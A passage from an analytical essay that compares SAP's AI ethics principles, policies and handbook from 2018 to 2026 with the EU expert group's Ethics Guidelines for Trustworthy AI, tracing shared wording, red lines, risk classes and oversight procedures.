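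A longer delay is harder to rule out, because nobody knows how soon the Commission would have acted without an ethics phase. Ramak Molavi Vasse’i alleged a delay in the title of a 2019 law-journal article, *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI: A Procrastination of Effective Law Enforcement*. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days, but in February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper instead. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group wrote that many members were disappointed, and they blamed the Commission for not listening to its own experts.

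When the draft law came out in 2021, Metzinger objected that it left out autonomous weapons, an omission he attributed to the arms lobby. He recalled that members of the group had also disagreed about these weapons. Many favoured restrictions, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments.

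## SAP's own AI rules compared with the group's text

SAP published its first AI principles in September 2018, three months before the expert group's first draft, so it cannot have copied them from the guidelines. Its AI ethics policy took effect in January 2022, almost three years after the final guidelines. Where the policy and the guidelines share sentences, SAP most probably took them from the group.

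### The seven principles of 2018

According to SAP, a steering committee of nine senior leaders from across the company wrote the principles. The text does not name them, so it is unclear whether Noga was one. SAP also set up an external AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which advises but has no formal say over individual products. In its training material, SAP claims to have been the first European technology company to publish such principles and form such a panel.

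| Requirement in the guidelines (2019) | Nearest SAP principle (2018) | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | "We design for people", and part of the transparency principle | Partial: customers and users get means of control, but not other people whom a decision affects |
| Technical robustness and safety | "We uphold quality and safety standards" | Close, but without a fallback plan |
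| Privacy and data governance | "We place data protection and privacy at our core" | Close |
| Transparency | "We strive for transparency and integrity in all that we do" | Partial: SAP explains its systems to customers, not decisions to the people concerned |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | "We enable businesses beyond bias" | Close |
| Societal and environmental well-being | "We engage with the wider societal challenges of AI" | Society only |
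| Accountability | None | SAP mentions its committee and panel, but not audits or redress |
| None | "We are driven by our values" | SAP commits itself to human rights and to trying to prevent misuse |

Schueler (2024), in *AI Ethics*, put the two lists side by side on a conference slide and commented that they repeat the same core requirements. The lists do cover the same subjects, but SAP wrote mainly for the companies that buy its software, and promised that they would always control how they deploy it. The group also considered the people affected by the software. Under the guidelines, a job applicant rejected by a CV-ranking program could ask for an explanation and redress, but SAP's 2018 principles offer neither.

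SAP raised some large questions not among the seven requirements, such as how society might have to adapt economic redistribution and whether AI should serve as a companion or caretaker. It presented these as subjects for debate and made no rules about them.

The overlap is weak evidence that SAP influenced the group, because privacy, fairness and transparency are standard subjects in lists of AI principles. Shared wording would be better evidence, but SAP's more distinctive phrases, such as "beyond bias", are not in the guidelines. The group could also have influenced SAP, since Noga had attended the group's first meeting before SAP published its principles.

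### The 2022 policy, passage by passage

SAP (2022) said its policy was built on the seven principles of 2018 and reprinted them on the first page of text. It did not mention the expert group, the guidelines or the assessment list. But it reused many of the group's sentences with few changes, and one of the policy's headings, "Human Agency and Oversight", is the name of the group's first requirement.

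| Subject | Words in both texts | What SAP changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | "every decision cycle of the system" | Left out the remark that this is often neither possible nor desirable |
| Human-on-the-loop | "human intervention during the design cycle of the system" | Nothing of substance |
| Human-in-command | "when and how to use the system in any particular situation" | Nothing of substance |
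| Explainability | "the technical processes of an AI system and the related human decisions" | Nothing of substance |
| Documentation | "data gathering and data labelling as well as the algorithms used" | Left out "to the best possible standard" |
| "Black box" systems, whose results are hard to explain | "other explicability measures" | Made the measures compulsory, but dropped the condition that the whole system respect fundamental rights |
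| Duties of developers | "implement and apply the requirements" | Added data scientists |
| Ethical dilemmas | "rather than intuition or random discretion" | Replaced "reflection" with "decision making" |
| No acceptable trade-off | "not proceed in that form" | Added "sale" to the activities that must stop |
| Chatbots | "social interaction is simulated" | Turned questions into rules |
| Purpose of AI | "human cognitive, social, and cultural skills" | Nothing of substance |

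Some of these matches would prove little alone, such as "human-in-the-loop", a term engineers used long before 2019. But two writers are unlikely to have come up with "intuition or random discretion" independently, and even less likely to have put it in the same kind of sentence about dilemmas and trade-offs. The word "explicability" also suggests that SAP drew on the group's text, because it is the group's name for one of its four principles and SAP wrote "explainability" everywhere except in the passage on black boxes.

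SAP's chatbot rule comes from the group's assessment list. In the 2019 version, the group asked developers whether a system encouraged people to develop attachment and empathy towards it, and whether it made clear that its social interaction was simulated and that it could not understand or feel. SAP required its systems not to encourage attachment or empathy and to signal the simulation, but left out the point about understanding and feeling. In ALTAI, the revised list of 2020, the group reworded the question about attachment and no longer mentioned empathy, so SAP probably worked from the 2019 text.

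The simplest explanation is that SAP's staff borrowed these sentences from a published document they knew well, since no known SAP text from before April 2019 contains any of them. SAP gave its AI Ethics Office to the team of its chief sustainability officer, and the person who held that post in 2019 had taught the openSAP course on the group's guidelines. In theory, SAP could have written some of the sentences first. It mentioned in its 2018 principles that it was developing operational guidelines, and Noga could have taken passages from those to the group.

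SAP also used other sources. Several passages closely resemble David Leslie's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019), a guide for the public sector from the Alan Turing Institute in London. These include the definition of AI ethics, the warning that data-driven technologies can "reproduce, reinforce, and amplify" existing discrimination, and the demand that development be "justifiable through and through". SAP did not name Leslie either. It seems to have assembled its policy from texts it found useful, relying on the group most for oversight, transparency and trade-offs.

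### What SAP changed

The group wrote about developing, deploying and using AI. A software company also decides what to sell and to whom, and SAP's most telling change was to add "sale" to the activities its rules cover. SAP gave its sales and consulting staff the duty that the group had given to deployers, which is to make sure that products and services meet the requirements.

SAP also replaced most of the group's "should" with "shall". That makes the rules sound stricter, and unlike the guidelines, they bind SAP's employees. But SAP introduced each list of rules by saying that employees "need to consider the following", which is weaker than telling them to comply.

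SAP also qualified several of its duties, promising clear explanations of automated decisions "as far as is practical", tests for unbiased output "where feasible" and the involvement of affected users "wherever possible". The group's own principle of explicability calls for explanations only as far as possible, so not all of SAP's qualifications depart from the guidelines. They do, however, leave product teams considerable discretion.

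The policy covers the seven requirements unevenly. Human oversight, bias and transparency have their own chapters, while SAP left most of privacy and safety to its existing data protection policy and product standards. The environment gets a single line, which calls for "minimum to no explicit damage". SAP required explanations good enough for people to challenge a decision based on their data, a requirement missing from its 2018 principles. But it did not provide for outside auditors.

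SAP also limited its own responsibility. It argued that because customers own and manage their data, it may know little about how they use its products. It promised to advise them and reserved the right to act if they violated the policy, but responsibility for a specific use "lies with the customer or partner". This is partly justified, because a software supplier can't watch every personnel department that uses its program. But it leaves the most important choice about human oversight, how carefully a recruiter checks a ranking, largely outside SAP's rules.

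The most practical addition is a procedure for doubtful cases. The group had suggested in general terms that top management should deal with critical concerns, and SAP specified who decides and in what order:

1. An employee with a doubt raises it with their own top-level business unit.
2. If the doubt remains, the employee writes to the AI Ethics Office, which convenes the AI Ethics Steering Committee.
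3. If the committee can't agree, it can refer the case to the Sustainability Council, made up of senior leaders from all parts of the company.
4. If the case has wider implications for SAP, the Executive Board may review the recommendation.

Employees can also report a concern anonymously through the whistleblower process. The sentence about unacceptable trade-offs has a force at SAP that it lacked in the guidelines, because somebody at the company has the authority to stop a product. But everyone who decides works for SAP, which earns money from the products, and the external advisory panel has no role in the procedure.

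### Red lines and risk classes in the 2023 handbook

SAP explained to its developers how to apply the policy in a handbook, which Lombana Diaz, Welsch and Wieczorek (2023), in *SAP AI Ethics Handbook*, updated in August 2023. They gave the policy's prohibitions the name that the expert group had abandoned, "red lines". A team whose product is built for one of the following purposes must stop work on it immediately:

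- surveillance that targets people in order to disregard or abuse their rights
- discrimination, or exclusion from the benefits of AI
- identifying people from anonymised data
- deception or unfair manipulation
- undermining public debate or elections
- intentional harm to users or others
- explicit damage to the environment

SAP's list of banned uses differs from the red lines Metzinger wanted. It omits autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. SAP bans facial recognition only if the surveillance is used to disregard or abuse people's rights, and a company that tracks its workers this way is unlikely to describe its purpose in those terms. SAP set a milder rule for disguised AI systems, requiring that they be made identifiable.

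Below the red lines, SAP has a class of high-risk uses that it allows only after the steering committee has assessed them. The handbook's criteria are the processing of personal data, the processing of sensitive personal data such as religion or biometrics, automated decisions, possible harm to people's well-being or rights, and use in certain fields, including employment, health care and law enforcement. According to the handbook, these criteria are based on AI that had caused harm in the past, such as Amazon's discriminatory recruiting tool. The list of fields also resembles the high-risk categories in the EU AI Act, whose draft had been public since 2021. The group's guidelines contain no such classes, so this part of SAP's system probably draws more on the draft law than on the guidelines.

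Suppose a team at SAP wanted to build the CV-ranking program for SuccessFactors, SAP's personnel software. The team would first fill in a risk classification form. The program would not cross a red line, even if it later turned out to mark down women, because its purpose is to sort applications. But it would be high-risk, because it would process personal data and be used in employment. The team might argue that a program that only ranks candidates makes no automated decisions, since the handbook exempts "any recommender system" from that criterion. The program would still be high-risk, though the exemption could matter in a field that is not on the list.

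The steering committee would then assess the program and could demand changes. After that, the team would work through the handbook's five stages, from the first idea to operation. Lombana Diaz and colleagues illustrate these stages with a fictional SuccessFactors team that builds a different product. The team discusses transparency with potential users, trains the model on balanced data, shows users the factors behind each result and adds a feedback function. Once a customer has the product, an engineer regularly checks it for unwanted bias.

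This is more specific than the assessment list about who does what and when. But the handbook, like the list, sets no maximum gap between men's and women's scores, so the engineer or the committee would have to decide how much bias is too much. The reviewers also depend on what the product team tells them. In SAP's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement*, Sebastian Wieczorek, one of the handbook's authors, explained that each review includes the product teams' declarations of how their product complies with the policy.

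### The change to UNESCO's principles

In September 2024 SAP replaced its seven principles with ten from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO's member states had adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, weeks before SAP's first policy took effect. SAP told Technology Magazine (2025) that it wanted to ground the policy in the Recommendation's human rights approach. According to E3 Magazine's *SAP's New AI Ethics Policy* (2024), the original policy had applied only to a select group of employees who developed AI products, and SAP also added generative AI to the handbook.

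The third version of SAP's policy took effect on 15 June 2026 and kept the ten principles. The first seven are for the teams that build AI. A system should do no more than its purpose requires (SAP calls this "proportionality"), be safe and secure, treat people fairly, and be sustainable. It should also protect privacy, stay under human oversight, and be open enough for people to understand its results. The last three, on governance, cover who answers for a system, how people learn about AI, and how SAP adapts its rules and works with outside groups.

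SAP's ten principles have almost the same names as UNESCO's, though SAP has since shortened "Proportionality and Do No Harm". This time SAP credited its source, and SAP (2026) labels the list "Adapted from UNESCO Recommendation". Most of the principles have counterparts among the group's seven requirements, but proportionality and awareness of AI do not.

SAP also named other frameworks it considered for the 2026 version: the OECD's AI principles, the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the American standards institute NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It did not name the group's guidelines, though they may have influenced that version indirectly through the AI Act.

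The red lines in the 2026 policy are stricter in two respects. The policy bans surveillance that targets individuals or groups, whether or not it is intended to abuse their rights, and it adds a ban on social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger's list. The AI Act also prohibits social scoring and is the likelier reason for that addition. But damage to the environment is no longer a red line. The policy is also firmer about SAP's customers, who are now "solely responsible" for using its systems lawfully and for their intended purpose.

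Some of the group's wording remains in SAP's rules. In the introduction to the 2026 policy, SAP wrote that AI systems must be "ethical, technically robust, and lawful", which is the group's definition of trustworthy AI in a different order, although SAP now calls it "Responsible AI". In the May 2026 edition of the handbook, Lombana Diaz and Welsch still tell employees to approach dilemmas through reasoned decisions "rather than intuition or random discretion". SAP also still uses the group's terms for human oversight. When it introduced the updated handbook, Bettina Laugwitz, a director for AI ethics at SAP, described technical experts as humans on the loop and business experts as humans in the loop.

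SAP names the group in its training material. The reading list for one of its courses includes the guidelines among six outside frameworks, after those of UNESCO and the OECD. It also lists ALTAI among the tools for assessing an AI system's impact.
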